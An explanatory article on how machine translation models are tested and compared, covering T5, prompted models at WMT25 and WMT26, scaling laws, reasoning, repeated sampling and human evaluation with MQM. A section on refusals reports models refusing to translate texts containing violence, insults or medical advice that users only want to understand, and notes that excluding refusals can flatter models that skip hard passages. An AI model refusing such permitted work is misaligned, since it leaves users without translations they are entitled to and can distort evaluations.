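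Unlike the final T5 models, mT5 was pretrained without labelled tasks. It can fill gaps in German or Hindi text, but it must be fine-tuned on translation pairs before it can translate. Its developers tested it on question answering and classification rather than on WMT, so a WMT score for "mT5" depends on who fine-tuned it and on what data. mT5 later became the basis of MetricX, a widely used translation metric.

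### Zero-shot and few-shot prompts

In 2020, OpenAI researchers showed that GPT-3, a decoder-only model with 175 billion parameters, could translate without fine-tuning. A zero-shot prompt contains only a request and the source text. A few-shot prompt also contains some finished translations, as in "English: The shop is shut. German: Der Laden ist zu. English: It closed early. German:". The model continues the pattern. The examples indicate the target language, answer format and style.

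*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports English-to-German scores of 24.6 BLEU with no examples, 26.2 with one and 29.7 with 64. The last score is not directly comparable with T5-11B's 32.1, because GPT-3 was tested on newstest2016 and T5 on newstest2014. One system that Edunov and colleagues trained scored 30.88 on the 2014 set and 34.98 on the 2016 set, so the real gap between T5 and GPT-3 was probably larger than the 2.4 points between their reported scores.

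A few-shot score also depends partly on the examples in the prompt, so readers need to know which ones were used. *Prompting PaLM for Translation* (Vilar et al., 2022) compared ways of choosing examples for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, including selecting ones that resembled the source text. It concluded that the quality of the example translations mattered most. Even with the best prompts, PaLM was still behind the leading specialised systems of the time.

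Developers trained later models to follow instructions, which made examples in the prompt less necessary. The WMT25 organisers ran all their language models zero-shot, according to the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. Some researchers still experiment with richer prompts. For WMT26, Kanojia and colleagues gave five models the organisers' instruction word for word, then added an analysis of the source, and then five example translations. For texts that came with a video or screenshot, they also tried adding a written description of it.

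### A prompt from WMT26

The instructions in the WMT26 test varied with the type of text, according to *ESTS at WMT26* (Martin, Bandarkar and Peng, 2026). News translations had to use a formal, journalistic style and keep the HTML intact. Translations of social media posts had to be informal and leave web addresses, hashtags and user names unchanged. For software texts, systems had to translate the wording inside a JSON file without changing its keys and placeholders.

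Wu and colleagues built their prompt around the organisers' instruction for each text. In a system message, they tell the model that it is a professional translator and add, "Follow the instruction and output only the translation, with no explanations." The organisers' instruction comes next. The user's message then names the two languages, asks for a single translation with nothing after it, and gives the source text. It ends with the name of the target language and a colon, so that the translation is the natural continuation.

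Prompt wording can matter more for later models than it did for T5, because a model tuned on one phrase may do worse when a tester uses another. The WMT25 organisers warned that their standard instruction might have hurt the performance of models trained on specific translation prompts, and they marked the EuroLLM and Tower models in their results for this reason. In 2026, Kanojia and colleagues ran two specialised translation models, TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5, with the prompts the models' developers intended.

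Developers can also make a model less sensitive to wording. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) found in *North Small Translate* that training their model on one fixed phrase made it overfit to that phrase. They replaced the phrase with thousands of paraphrases, translated these into all the languages the model supports, and varied the format of the source text.

### Getting a clean translation out of the response

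A language model may begin with "Here is the translation:", offer two alternatives or add a note about a difficult word. A human reader can ignore these additions, but an overlap metric scores them as part of the translation. For example, if the reference is "The cat sat on the mat ." and a model responds "Sure ! Here is the translation : The cat sat on the mat .", the translation is perfect, but the seven extra tokens reduce the BLEU score from 100 to 43.2. The same preamble would lower the score less in a longer text.

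Researchers therefore ask for the translation alone, as Wu and colleagues did, or remove any other text afterwards. A script that keeps only the first line works for single sentences but would delete most of a document with several paragraphs. Removing everything before the first colon could damage the translation of a source that contains a colon.

Two researchers who clean the same responses differently can report different scores for the same model. *TransClean* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) provides a test for cleaning methods, made up of 9,900 pairs that each contain a cluttered translation and its clean version. Language models generated most of the clutter by imitating patterns found in real outputs, because marking the clean part by hand would have required experts in many languages. A smaller set contains real cases.

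Translation systems sometimes copied the source text even before models were prompted to translate. In 2018, Edunov and colleagues found that about 0.5 per cent of their German system's outputs were copies of the English source. Replacing these with another model's translations raised the BLEU score on newstest2018 from 46.39 to 46.53.

Prompted models can also produce the wrong language. After Kanojia and colleagues used automatic metrics to select the best translations for WMT26, a language detector flagged 154 of the 3,277 selected documents. Nine were false alarms in Indonesian. The rest included 51 of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh but were in Russian. Broken file structure was more common. Over a third of the candidate translations for HTML and JSON documents failed the structure check.

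### Refusals and failed requests

A model may refuse to translate a text because it contains violence, insults or medical advice, even though the user only wants to understand it. The WMT26 programme listed by Machine Translate includes a test set on this problem, "I'm Sorry, I Can't Translate That" by Lisa Vasileva. The test set also covers invented content and overlong responses.

The tester has to decide how to score a refusal. Suppose a model translates 980 of 1,000 passages with an average score of 80 and refuses the other 20. If the tester leaves the refusals out, the score is 80. If the tester counts them as zero, the score is 78.4, which may change the order of two close systems. Leaving refusals out also means that each model is scored on a slightly different set of passages, which benefits models that refuse difficult ones.

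A third option is to retry with shorter inputs. The WMT25 organisers first requested a translation of the whole document and, if this failed, requested one paragraph at a time. This produced translations for more texts, but a model that failed on the whole document then had to translate each paragraph without the surrounding context.

### Translating whole documents

T5's developers trained it on sequences of up to 512 tokens and tested it on single sentences. A current model can take a document of several thousand words, so it can use the same name for a character throughout and work out what a pronoun such as "it" refers to. But the whole translation then depends on one response, and the tester has to match each part to the corresponding part of the source.

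In the mailing-list thread *Questions about WMT26 General MT and MT Test Suites*, the organisers explained that blank lines and some HTML tags mark the segments for annotators. If a model merges two paragraphs, the segments no longer match.

Kocmi and colleagues tested how systems handle long texts by joining two stories from WMT25 into one text of about 9,900 words and asking each system to translate it in a single request. They did this for nine target languages, split each translation into 85 segments, and scored the segments from 0 to 100 with the neural metric xCOMET. The commercial service DeepL scored 56.5 and the language model Mistral Large 3 scored 20.0. On the ordinary WMT26 documents, which were scored by a language model instead, DeepL scored 81.4 and Mistral Large 3 scored 81.6. Cohere's 2025 translation model scored 70.0 on the ordinary documents and 0.0 on the long text. Missing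 passages and lost paragraph breaks can both ruin the long-text score, so it doesn't measure translation quality alone.

Kocmi and colleagues could not tell whether DeepL splits a long text before translating it. Other teams, including Liao and Melero (2026) in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, report that they split long texts. Their model can hold 8,192 tokens, including the source, a glossary and the translation. When given full documents, the model was likely to stop early or repeat itself, so Liao and Melero divided them at line breaks into chunks of about 500 words. This avoids most failures, but the model cannot use information from an earlier chunk.

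### Why fine-tuned and prompted scores are not like for like

The following table compares T5's test with two more recent ways of running models on WMT.

| | T5, tested by Raffel and colleagues | Language models run by the WMT25 organisers | WMT26 entry by Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training by the tester | Fine-tuning on WMT pairs, separately for each direction | None | None |
| Text per request | Usually a sentence | A document, or a paragraph after a failure | A document |
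| Instruction | Fixed prefix | Supplied with the test | Supplied with the test, plus the team's own |
| Translations generated | One, by beam search | Normally one | 16, from two models |
| Main evaluation | BLEU | Human annotators for selected systems, automatic metrics for the rest | Human annotators |

Fine-tuning adapts a model to the kind of text in the test. T5's training pairs included news commentary, and its developers selected the checkpoint that did best on earlier WMT news. This can add several BLEU points. When Edunov and colleagues added back-translated news to a small training set, the score rose by 2.6 BLEU on a news test but by at most 1.2 on a mixed one. A prompted model may translate as accurately as a fine-tuned one but use different words from the WMT reference translations, which lowers its BLEU score.

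T5's three results also come from three copies of the model, each fine-tuned for one translation task. When Raffel and colleagues trained one baseline model on all their tasks together, without fine-tuning it for each, its French validation score was 36.3, compared with 39.8 with fine-tuning. A prompted model uses the same parameters for every language, and often for writing code and holding conversations too. But it may have trained on far more translated text than T5 did, possibly including the test itself.

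The amount of computation at test time also differs. For each document, Wu and colleagues generated 16 translations and made 142 requests to a judge model to choose among them. In the 2025 round, the organisers switched reasoning off for Qwen3-235B but set no limit on how much Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason before translating. This multiplied Gemini's output by 6.6 and made it the most expensive model in the test.

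Such differences remain even when every system gets the same prompt. Kocmi and colleagues ran all systems zero-shot and without extra search, but they allowed reasoning in competing models that support it, which their own model does not. In a separate test, they had their model mark the errors in its first draft and then correct them, which raised its score from 83.6 to 84.4. The lead author also organises the WMT General task, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

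A fine-tuned score measures how well a model can learn a particular translation task, while a zero-shot score measures what a user gets from a simple request. To show that one model is better than another, a developer needs to run both models in the same way on the same texts.

### Constrained and unconstrained tracks

WMT partly addresses this problem with its constrained and unconstrained tracks. WMT (2025) replaced the earlier constrained, open and closed tracks with these two. Constrained systems are ranked only against each other, while unconstrained systems compete with all systems.

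The constrained track's limit of 20 billion parameters applies to the final system, and WMT requires a team that combines several models to add up their sizes. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but all their parameters count toward the limit. North Small Translate, for example, uses 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters at a time. Cohere has published the model, but it is too large for the constrained track by either count. T5-11B would be small enough, but GPT-3 would not.

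Teams may use larger models during development. For example, they can have a very large model translate millions of sentences and train a small one on the results, a technique called distillation. Systems in the constrained track are therefore limited in size and available for other researchers to download and study, but their development costs can differ. Teams may also fine-tune their model or only prompt it, and may generate one translation or many.

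The tracks also affected which systems the organisers selected for human evaluation in 2025. For each language pair, they first selected the eight constrained systems with the best automatic scores, then filled about ten more places with the best remaining systems from either track. A small public model could therefore be selected over a commercial one with a higher automatic score.

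## How translation scores change with model size and training data

Developers often show that a new model translates better than a smaller, older one. The new model has usually also trained on more text and better examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Several experiments come closer by changing one factor at a time.

### Four times the compute for T5

T5's developers tested several ways of using four times as much computation as their 220-million-parameter baseline. They trained the same model for longer, trained larger models, and averaged the predictions of four separately trained copies for each token (an ensemble). The table gives BLEU scores on the validation sets for translation out of English.

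| Use of the extra computation | German | French | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 26.98 | 39.82 | 27.65 |
| Four times the training steps | 27.08 | 40.66 | 27.93 |
| Twice the size and twice the steps | 27.52 | 41.03 | 28.19 |
| Four times the size | 27.47 | 40.71 | 28.10 |
| Ensemble of four models | 28.05 | 40.53 | 28.57 |

Every option raised every score, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The 0.1-point gain in German from longer training is within the normal variation between runs of the same model. The ensemble did best in German and Romanian, but it needs four times as much computation per translation. Extra computation helped far more on some other tasks. The model with four times the parameters gained almost 7 points on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

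Pretraining the baseline on about 1 trillion tokens instead of 34 billion added 0.5 BLEU points in German and French and 0.7 in Romanian. T5-Base, which is the same size and was pretrained on the same amount of text, scored another 0.6 to 1.1 points higher because of changes to the training recipe, such as mixing translation pairs into the pretraining text. The developers made several changes at once, so this comparison can't separate their effects, but the combined gain was about as large as the gain from using thirty times as much text, or larger.

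### A scaling law for encoders and decoders

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of trained models, that predicts how performance changes with model size or training data. Most of these laws predict cross-entropy loss instead of a translation score. To compute the loss, the model is given a source sentence and its reference translation, and it assigns a probability p to each reference token based on the source and the tokens before it. It doesn't generate a translation of its own. The loss is the average of −ln p, so lower is better. For example, the loss is 0.69 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, and 1.39 if it gives every token 1/4.

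Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained encoder-decoder models with up to about 3 billion parameters to translate between English and German. Unlike T5, these models had no pretraining. They learned from 2.2 billion sentence pairs from the web, enough to ensure that a shortage of data would not hold back the larger ones. The total number of parameters did not predict the loss well, because it mattered where the parameters were. The law therefore treats the encoder and decoder separately:

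L = α × (B_enc ÷ N_enc)^p × (B_dec ÷ N_dec)^q + L∞

N_enc and N_dec are the numbers of parameters in the encoder and decoder, and B_enc and B_dec are the corresponding numbers for a baseline model with six layers in each part. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because a source text usually has several good translations and no model can predict with certainty which one the translator chose. The rest is the reducible loss, which equals α for the baseline. The exponents p and q determine how fast the reducible loss shrinks as the model grows. If they add up to 0.5, for example, quadrupling the size of both parts halves it.

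Ghorbani and colleagues fitted the law to models with only the encoder or only the decoder enlarged. The fitted law also predicted the loss of models with both enlarged together, explaining 99.8 per cent of the variation on one test set. On every test set, q was larger than p, so enlarging the decoder lowered the loss more than enlarging the encoder did. But at the same loss, the models with enlarged encoders produced translations with higher BLEU scores, so choosing between the two designs by loss alone could favour the one that translates worse.

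### Why BLEU can fall while the loss improves

The language in which the test text was originally written made a larger difference. On source-original tests, where the reference is a translator's work, a model 2.5 times the size of the baseline was enough to bring the reducible loss below 0.05. On target-original tests, Ghorbani and colleagues estimated that this would take a model 11 times the size of the baseline. These models have about 0.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, not counting those that convert between tokens and numbers.

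They suggest that translationese is the reason. A moderately large model can learn to predict a translator's usual wording, but a model needs more capacity to predict the idioms and sentence structures of someone writing freely in German.

As models grew, their loss on target-original text fell and BLEU rose, roughly according to the power law BLEU = c × L^(−k), where L is the loss. On source-original text, the loss also kept falling, but BLEU began to fall beyond a certain model size. The largest models scored lower than medium-sized ones throughout training, so training for too long does not explain this decline.

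The experiment doesn't establish why BLEU fell instead of levelling off. Larger models may write more natural German, which shares fewer words with a translator's German. However, BLEURT, a neural metric that gives more credit for paraphrases, showed the same decline. The decoding settings may also have caused the drop, because Ghorbani and colleagues tuned beam search for the baseline and used the same settings for every model. But larger models kept improving on target-original text with those settings. Human judgements could have shown whether the translations were getting worse, but the study relied on automatic metrics.

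About half of newstest2014 is target-original, meaning it was first written in the target language, and larger models kept gaining BLEU on this kind of text. WMT24++ starts from English texts, so its tests of translation out of English are source-original. Increasing size within the same series of models could therefore bring a steady benefit on newstest2014 and a smaller one on WMT24++.

Ghorbani and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained models on German web text that a 380-million-parameter model had translated into English. Loss on the test sets stopped improving once the trained models reached about 400 million parameters, and it was worse for larger models. They suspect that the translating model limits how large models trained on its translations can usefully be, but they did not test this with a larger translating model.

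Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021) proposed a different link between loss and BLEU in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*. In much smaller models, with 393,000 to 56 million parameters, they found an exponential relationship, BLEU = C × e^(−kL). Each reduction of 0.1 in the loss therefore multiplies BLEU by the same factor. With k = 2, for example, that reduction would raise a score of 25.0 to 30.5. If the relationship held everywhere, developers could predict translation scores from the loss, which takes little computation.

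### Pretraining on the right languages

In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) tested how translation scores change with the amount of pretraining text when models are pretrained and then fine-tuned. They pretrained T5 models with 3 billion and 770 million parameters on web text in English, German, French or Romanian, or in a mix of English and one other language. The main runs lasted a million steps, or about 131 billion tokens, without repeating any text. At intervals, they fine-tuned a saved copy of the model on WMT data for translating English to German, French or Romanian. This let them compare scores after different amounts of pretraining while keeping the model size fixed.

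The amount of fine-tuning data also varied. For German, the full set had 3 billion tokens and the smaller samples had 31 million and 6 million. The full French set had 21 billion tokens, and the full Romanian set had 312 million.

When the pretraining languages suited the task, BLEU, COMET (a neural metric) and ROUGE (another overlap metric) all followed the law

f(D) = (log(A × D^α))^β

where D is the number of pretraining tokens and log is the natural logarithm. Isik and colleagues fitted A, α and β separately for each combination of pretraining text and fine-tuning set. They used the four checkpoints with the least pretraining for this and checked the predictions against the later ones.

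For a model pretrained on half English and half German, then fine-tuned on 6 million tokens, the fitted values are log A = −180.75, α = 9.00 and β = 0.75. With 10 billion pretraining tokens, the natural logarithm of D is 23.03, so the predicted BLEU score is (−180.75 + 9.00 × 23.03)^0.75, or 11.7. The predicted score rises to 13.7 with 20 billion tokens, 18.0 with 100 billion and 19.8 with 200 billion, though 200 billion is beyond the range of the experiment. Each doubling adds about two points, but going from 100 to 200 billion tokens requires ten times as much new text as going from 10 to 20 billion.

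With all 3 billion fine-tuning tokens, the fitted law predicts a gain of only about 0.6 points from the first doubling. When fine-tuning data was plentiful, Isik and colleagues found that pretraining gave little or no advantage. This agrees with T5's result for French, where pretraining added almost nothing because the fine-tuning set was large.

To measure how well the pretraining languages match a translation task, Isik and colleagues defined an alignment score:

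alignment = s × t + 0.7 × s + 0.8 × t

Here s and t are the shares of the source and target languages in the pretraining text. For English to French, a mix of half English and half French scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. English-only text scores 0.7, because s is 1 and t is 0, and French-only text scores 0.8. The English web text used to pretrain the original T5 scores about 0.7 for all three of the model's translation tasks.

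For English to French, the scores did not follow the law when the pretraining text contained no French. With English-only pretraining and fine-tuning sets of 42 million or 210 million tokens, BLEU and COMET rose at first, then fluctuated or fell as pretraining continued. The loss on the translation task kept falling smoothly, so a developer who looked only at the loss would have kept adding English text. Short translations were not the cause, because BLEU's brevity penalty was 1 in all the experiments. The smaller model, with 770 million parameters, had the same problem.

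French-only pretraining did not cause this problem and worked almost as well as the balanced mix. Isik and colleagues suggest that text in the target language matters more because the model has to generate text in it.

The alignment score is a weak predictor. English-only text scores 0.7 for German and Romanian too, yet BLEU rose steadily for both. Even pretraining on French alone, which has an alignment score of 0 for English to German, gave a regular curve, though French and German are fairly different. Isik and colleagues also chose the weights of 0.7 and 0.8 themselves rather than fitting them to the results. They therefore advise fine-tuning a few early checkpoints to see whether the translation scores follow the law.

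The French results also contradict the exponential relationship between loss and BLEU that Gordon, Duh and Kaplan proposed. For German, BLEU rose as loss fell, but for French the two sometimes rose or fell together.

### GPT-3 and PaLM

Translation scores rose much more steeply with model size for the first large prompted models than for fine-tuned T5. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same amount of text. With a few examples in the prompt, BLEU rose with size in all six directions tested, and the models translated better into English than out of it. Google trained PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and its BLEU scores also rose with size and showed no sign of levelling off.

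Even the smallest T5 learned from a large set of translated sentence pairs during fine-tuning. GPT-3 had only the translations and non-English text in its training data, and about 93 per cent of the words in that data were English. Larger models probably learn more from rare material in their training data, which would make size matter more for prompted translation than for fine-tuned translation.

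### Size and tuning in the models of 2026

Developers now often take a general language model trained on many languages and train it further for translation. Shang, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this with three sizes of Google's open Gemma 3 models in *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation*. They continued pretraining on translated and ordinary text in 46 languages, then fine-tuned the models on about 264,000 high-quality translation pairs. The table gives XCOMET scores out of 100 for translation from English on WMT24++. The original models received eight example translations in the prompt.

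| Parameters | Original Gemma 3 | After further training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 53.99 | 76.14 | 22.15 |
| 4 billion | 71.43 | 83.27 | 11.84 |
| 12 billion | 78.02 | 85.09 | 7.07 |

Further training helped the smallest model most. It raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score above that of the original 4-billion-parameter model and close to that of the original 12-billion-parameter model. It also shrank the gap between the 1-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter models from 24 points to 9.

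Part of the gain may be specific to XCOMET, because Shang and colleagues used it to help select the translations for fine-tuning. But the same pattern appears in spBLEU on FLORES+, a successor to FLORES-101, where further training added 15.2 points for the smallest model and 3.0 for the largest.

Shang and colleagues also varied the amount of continued pretraining, from 0.1 billion to 3 billion tokens per language. Each increase improved the translations, but the gains shrank, especially for larger models. Larger models also needed fewer examples in fine-tuning. About 100,000 pairs were enough for good results in all 46 languages, even though only 154 of them paired Chinese with a language other than English. The models had evidently learned most of what they needed for those directions before fine-tuning.

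The choice of starting model can also matter more than size. Before any further training, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters scored 71.43 on WMT24++, slightly higher than the 70.56 scored by Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion. The two families differ in training data, vocabulary and design, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the gap.

*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes Google's own translation models, which also start from Gemma 3. The team fine-tuned them on human translations and on translations by the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini produced 128 candidates for each source text, and the team selected the best with help from a version of the neural metric MetricX. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates translations and training makes highly scored ones more likely. The table compares the models'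 MetricX scores on WMT24++ with human error scores on WMT25 texts, averaged over ten directions. Professional translators marked the errors and weighted them by severity. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Model | MetricX, WMT24++ | Human error score, WMT25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 6.97 | |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 4.86 | |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 4.04 | 6.43 |
| TranslateGemma, 4 billion | 5.32 | |
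| TranslateGemma, 12 billion | 3.60 | 7.94 |
| TranslateGemma, 27 billion | 3.09 | 5.85 |

Tuning appears to improve MetricX scores more than doubling the model's size does. The tuned 12-billion-parameter model scores 3.60, against 4.04 for the untuned 27-billion-parameter model (lower is better). The tuned model also does better on COMET, with 83.5 against 83.1.

The human evaluation gives the opposite order. The tuned 12-billion-parameter model had a worse error score than the untuned 27-billion-parameter model in seven of the ten directions, a better one in two and the same in one. Its biggest deficit was in English to Serbian, where it scored 15.8 and the larger model scored 10.4. Among the tuned models, going from 12 to 27 billion parameters improved the average human score by 2.1 points, while tuning the 27-billion-parameter model improved it by 0.6. On MetricX, tuning had a larger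 effect than the increase in size.

The two evaluations used different texts and languages, which may partly explain why they disagree. MetricX was also one of the rewards in the reinforcement learning, so it may overstate the gains from tuning. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* describes the smaller tuned model as competitive with the larger untuned one, especially for languages with plenty of training data. That is a fair description for Italian, but in German the smaller model's error score was 3.2, against 2.2 for the larger one. The tuned 12-billion-parameter model therefore translates better than the untuned 27-billion-parameter one according to the automatic metrics, but not according to human readers in most of the directions tested.

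Two generations of Tencent's translation models also show how much scores can change without a larger model. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) compares the second and third generations on 20 of the 23 WMT26 directions. Two LLM judges, TransRubric and GEMBA, scored the translations out of 100.

| Model size | Hy-MT2, TransRubric | Hy-MT3, TransRubric | Hy-MT2, GEMBA | Hy-MT3, GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
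| 1.8 billion | 53.59 | 70.62 | 55.84 | 70.39 |
| 7 billion | 66.30 | 81.74 | 69.20 | 79.82 |
| 30 billion | 73.03 | 85.63 | 75.39 | 81.07 |

The new 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the old 30-billion-parameter one under both judges. One reason is that Tencent increased the supported languages from 38 to 102, and a large model cannot make up for having seen hardly any text in a language. On a separate test of translation between Chinese and 64 less common languages, the new 1.8-billion-parameter model scored 73.48 and the old 30-billion-parameter model 63.89.

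The largest Hy-MT3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It stores more parameters than the 7-billion-parameter model but uses only 3 billion of them for each token, so it does less computation per token. Comparing the two shows the benefit of storing more parameters, though their designs also differ.

Larger models still scored higher on texts that require specialist knowledge. On a benchmark of long, knowledge-intensive Chinese and English texts, the three Hy-MT3 models scored 76.44, 83.91 and 88.93 on TransRubric, from smallest to largest. Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.8-Max scored 92.30, although it was only about one point ahead of the best Hy-MT3 on WMT26. Tencent's team suggests that larger models can store more facts about the world. A translator may need such facts to recognise a technical term or a person's name.

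### How the metric changes the curve

The benefit of size also depends on the metric. On WMT26, the 30-billion-parameter Hy-MT3 scores 3.9 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter version with TransRubric and 1.3 points higher with GEMBA. Both metrics run from 0 to 100, but a point may not represent the same improvement in quality on each.

Neural metrics can also make improvements look small when scores are already high. After further training, Shang and colleagues' models scored 88.17, 89.70 and 90.16 on COMET for translation from English on FLORES+, in order of size. On spBLEU they scored 35.07, 39.56 and 41.24. A reader might conclude from COMET that size hardly matters, but from spBLEU that translation improves steadily with size. Neither set of scores shows how much better the translations are for a human reader.

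Metrics can rank models differently, so whether a larger model appears better can depend on the metric. On the same test, NLLB, an encoder-decoder model with 54.5 billion parameters, scored 38.05 on spBLEU, while TranslateGemma, with 12 billion, scored 31.05. On COMET, TranslateGemma scored higher, with 89.08 to NLLB's 87.89. NLLB may have scored higher on spBLEU because it stays closer to the wording of the references.

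### Reasoning before translating

Developers can also use more computation when the model translates, for example by letting it write out intermediate reasoning before the final translation. In *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026) ran four models with and without reasoning on nine WMT24++ translation directions and scored the results with a version of XCOMET.

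| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Command A Reasoning | 78.3 | 77.3 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 80.4 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 78.6 |

Reasoning lowered the average score for all four models, and the only improvement in a single direction was Claude's, from English to Persian. In their reasoning, the models mostly went through the source piece by piece and translated each part once. Rajaee and colleagues counted the words "Wait" and "Alternatively" to measure how often a model considered an alternative. These words occurred 1.56 times per text in Command A Reasoning's output and almost never in the other models' output.

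They then fine-tuned Command A Reasoning on 28,000 texts. Training on the translations alone raised its score from 77.3 to 81.5. When the examples also included reasoning (a draft, a check for accuracy and a revision for fluency), the score rose to 82.0. Most of the gain came from good example translations. The reasoning may have added little partly because first drafts are often good enough already. When the researchers had a strong model revise its translations of 320,000 documents, fewer than a tenth improved substantially.

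Results for reasoning are more favourable in newer models. The *Hy-MT3* report includes ten general models that Tencent's team ran on WMT26 with and without reasoning. All ten scored higher with reasoning, by 0.9 to 8.9 points on TransRubric and 0.4 to 4.3 on GEMBA. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained the most on both, but it is also one of the two models that produce the TransRubric score.

The two studies differ in their models, texts and metrics, so it is unclear why they disagree. The newer models' reasoning may be more useful for translation. WMT26 texts also come with instructions about style and format, which reasoning may help a model follow. LLM judges may also detect improvements that XCOMET misses, or give higher scores to the kind of text that reasoning models write. Having human annotators score the older and newer models' translations of the same texts would help separate these explanations.

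### Choosing among several translations

Another way to use more computation is to produce several translations and keep the best. *Ladders in Chaos* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simpler setting than the same team's WMT26 entry, which combined GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Models translated WMT24++ texts from English into six languages up to 30 times. In the parallel method, each attempt was independent. In the sequential method, the model received its earlier attempts and a request to "translate again for a better version". CometKiwi, a metric that needs no reference translation, then selected one of the translations.

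| Model | First attempt | Second sequential attempt | Best of 30, parallel | Best of 30, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.42 | 78.71 | 81.46 | 80.86 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 81.33 | 82.11 | 83.47 | 83.28 |

Without a metric to choose between attempts, a second attempt helped both models a little, but further attempts soon stopped helping and sometimes made the translation worse. The model improved more reliably when it was given only its first and most recent attempts, which raised the sequential best-of-30 COMET scores to 81.42 and 83.72.

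Part of the gain from a second attempt comes from context. When a model first translates a pair of sentences, it translates the first sentence without having its translation of the second to build on. On the second attempt, it can see its earlier translations of both. Wu and colleagues checked this by placing each sentence first in one pair and second in another. On the first attempt, sentences scored lower when they came first in the pair, but this difference almost disappeared on the second attempt.

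Human annotators confirmed that the second attempt was better than the first in accuracy, fluency and style. With 30 attempts, they found the sequential translations less accurate than the parallel ones but more fluent, which makes mistranslations harder for users to notice. Accuracy possibly falls because a model that keeps rewriting its own text gradually attends less to the source.

With CometKiwi used to select from 30 parallel attempts, the 4-billion-parameter model slightly outscored a single attempt by the 32-billion-parameter model on COMET, by 81.46 to 81.33. On MetricX, where lower is better, the larger model's single attempt was still ahead, by 3.98 to 4.16. Repeated sampling can thus roughly match a larger model on these metrics, but the smaller model's 30 attempts require nearly four times as much computation as the larger model's one, even before CometKiwi scores the candidates.

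## How people judge the translations

When automatic metrics and human readers disagree about which model translates better, researchers usually trust the readers. But human judgements vary with who the annotators are, what they see on the screen and how much time they take. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes how WMT's method has changed. In 2006, participants in the competition rated translations for accuracy and fluency on five-point scales. From 2008 to 2016 they ranked competing translations, and in 2017 WMT switched to direct assessment.

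### Direct assessment

In direct assessment, an annotator reads a translation and scores it from 0 to 100, without marking errors. In the 2020 round, annotators scored one segment at a time and could see the rest of the document. For translation out of English, researchers and translators compared the output with the source. For translation into English, crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, compared it with a reference translation, so they didn't need to know the source language.

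Some annotators are stricter than others. The organisers therefore convert each score into a z-score before averaging the scores for each system:

z = (score − annotator's mean score) ÷ standard deviation of the annotator's scores

A raw score of 80 becomes a z-score of +1 if the annotator's scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, but −1 if they average 85 with a standard deviation of 5. Using z-scores can change the ranking when systems are close. In the 2020 Chinese-to-English task, the raw averages of eight leading systems were within 1.5 points of each other. DeepMind's system had the highest raw average but came sixth on z-scores, while VolcTrans moved from fifth to first.

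The correction can also mislead, because an annotator who happens to receive weak translations looks strict. In 2020, annotators also judged different documents for different systems. After the organisers removed unreliable annotators, an average of only 0.47 ratings per segment remained for English to German and 0.86 for Chinese to English.

### MQM

MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) is a general framework for scoring a translation based on its errors, and researchers choose the error types that suit their purpose. In the version that Freitag and colleagues developed for WMT texts, a professional translator reads the source and translation side by side, highlights each error, and selects its type and severity.

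| Category | Error types |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Addition, omission, mistranslation, untranslated text |
| Fluency | Punctuation, spelling, grammar, register, inconsistency, garbled characters |
| Terminology | Wrong term for the context, inconsistent use |
| Style | Awkward wording |
| Locale convention | Wrong format for addresses, currency, dates, names, telephone numbers or times |

A major error may confuse or mislead the reader and adds 5 points to the segment's score. A minor error is noticeable but doesn't mislead, and adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation. Annotators can also record a personal preference as a neutral remark, which adds no points. They mark at most five errors per segment. If a segment is too garbled for them to identify separate errors, they mark all of it as a "non-translation", which adds 25 points. Scores therefore run from 0 (perfect) to 25.

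Suppose the German source is "Die Bank hat am Freitag früher geschlossen. Kunden, die Geld abheben wollten, standen vor verschlossener Tür." A system translates it as "The bank closed later on Friday. Customers which wanted to withdraw money stood in front of a locked door." An annotator might mark three errors:

| Marked words | Problem | Type and severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| later | *früher* means "earlier" | Mistranslation, major | 5 |
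| which | Should be "who" | Grammar, minor | 1 |
| stood in front of a locked door | Too literal; "found the doors locked" is more natural | Awkward wording, minor | 1 |

The segment scores 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. If a second annotator accepts the last phrase and gives 6, the average is 6.5. If the system makes no errors in nine other segments, its average score across all ten is 0.65. An annotator who considered "later" a minor error would give 3 instead of 7, while removing both of the other errors would only lower the score to 5.

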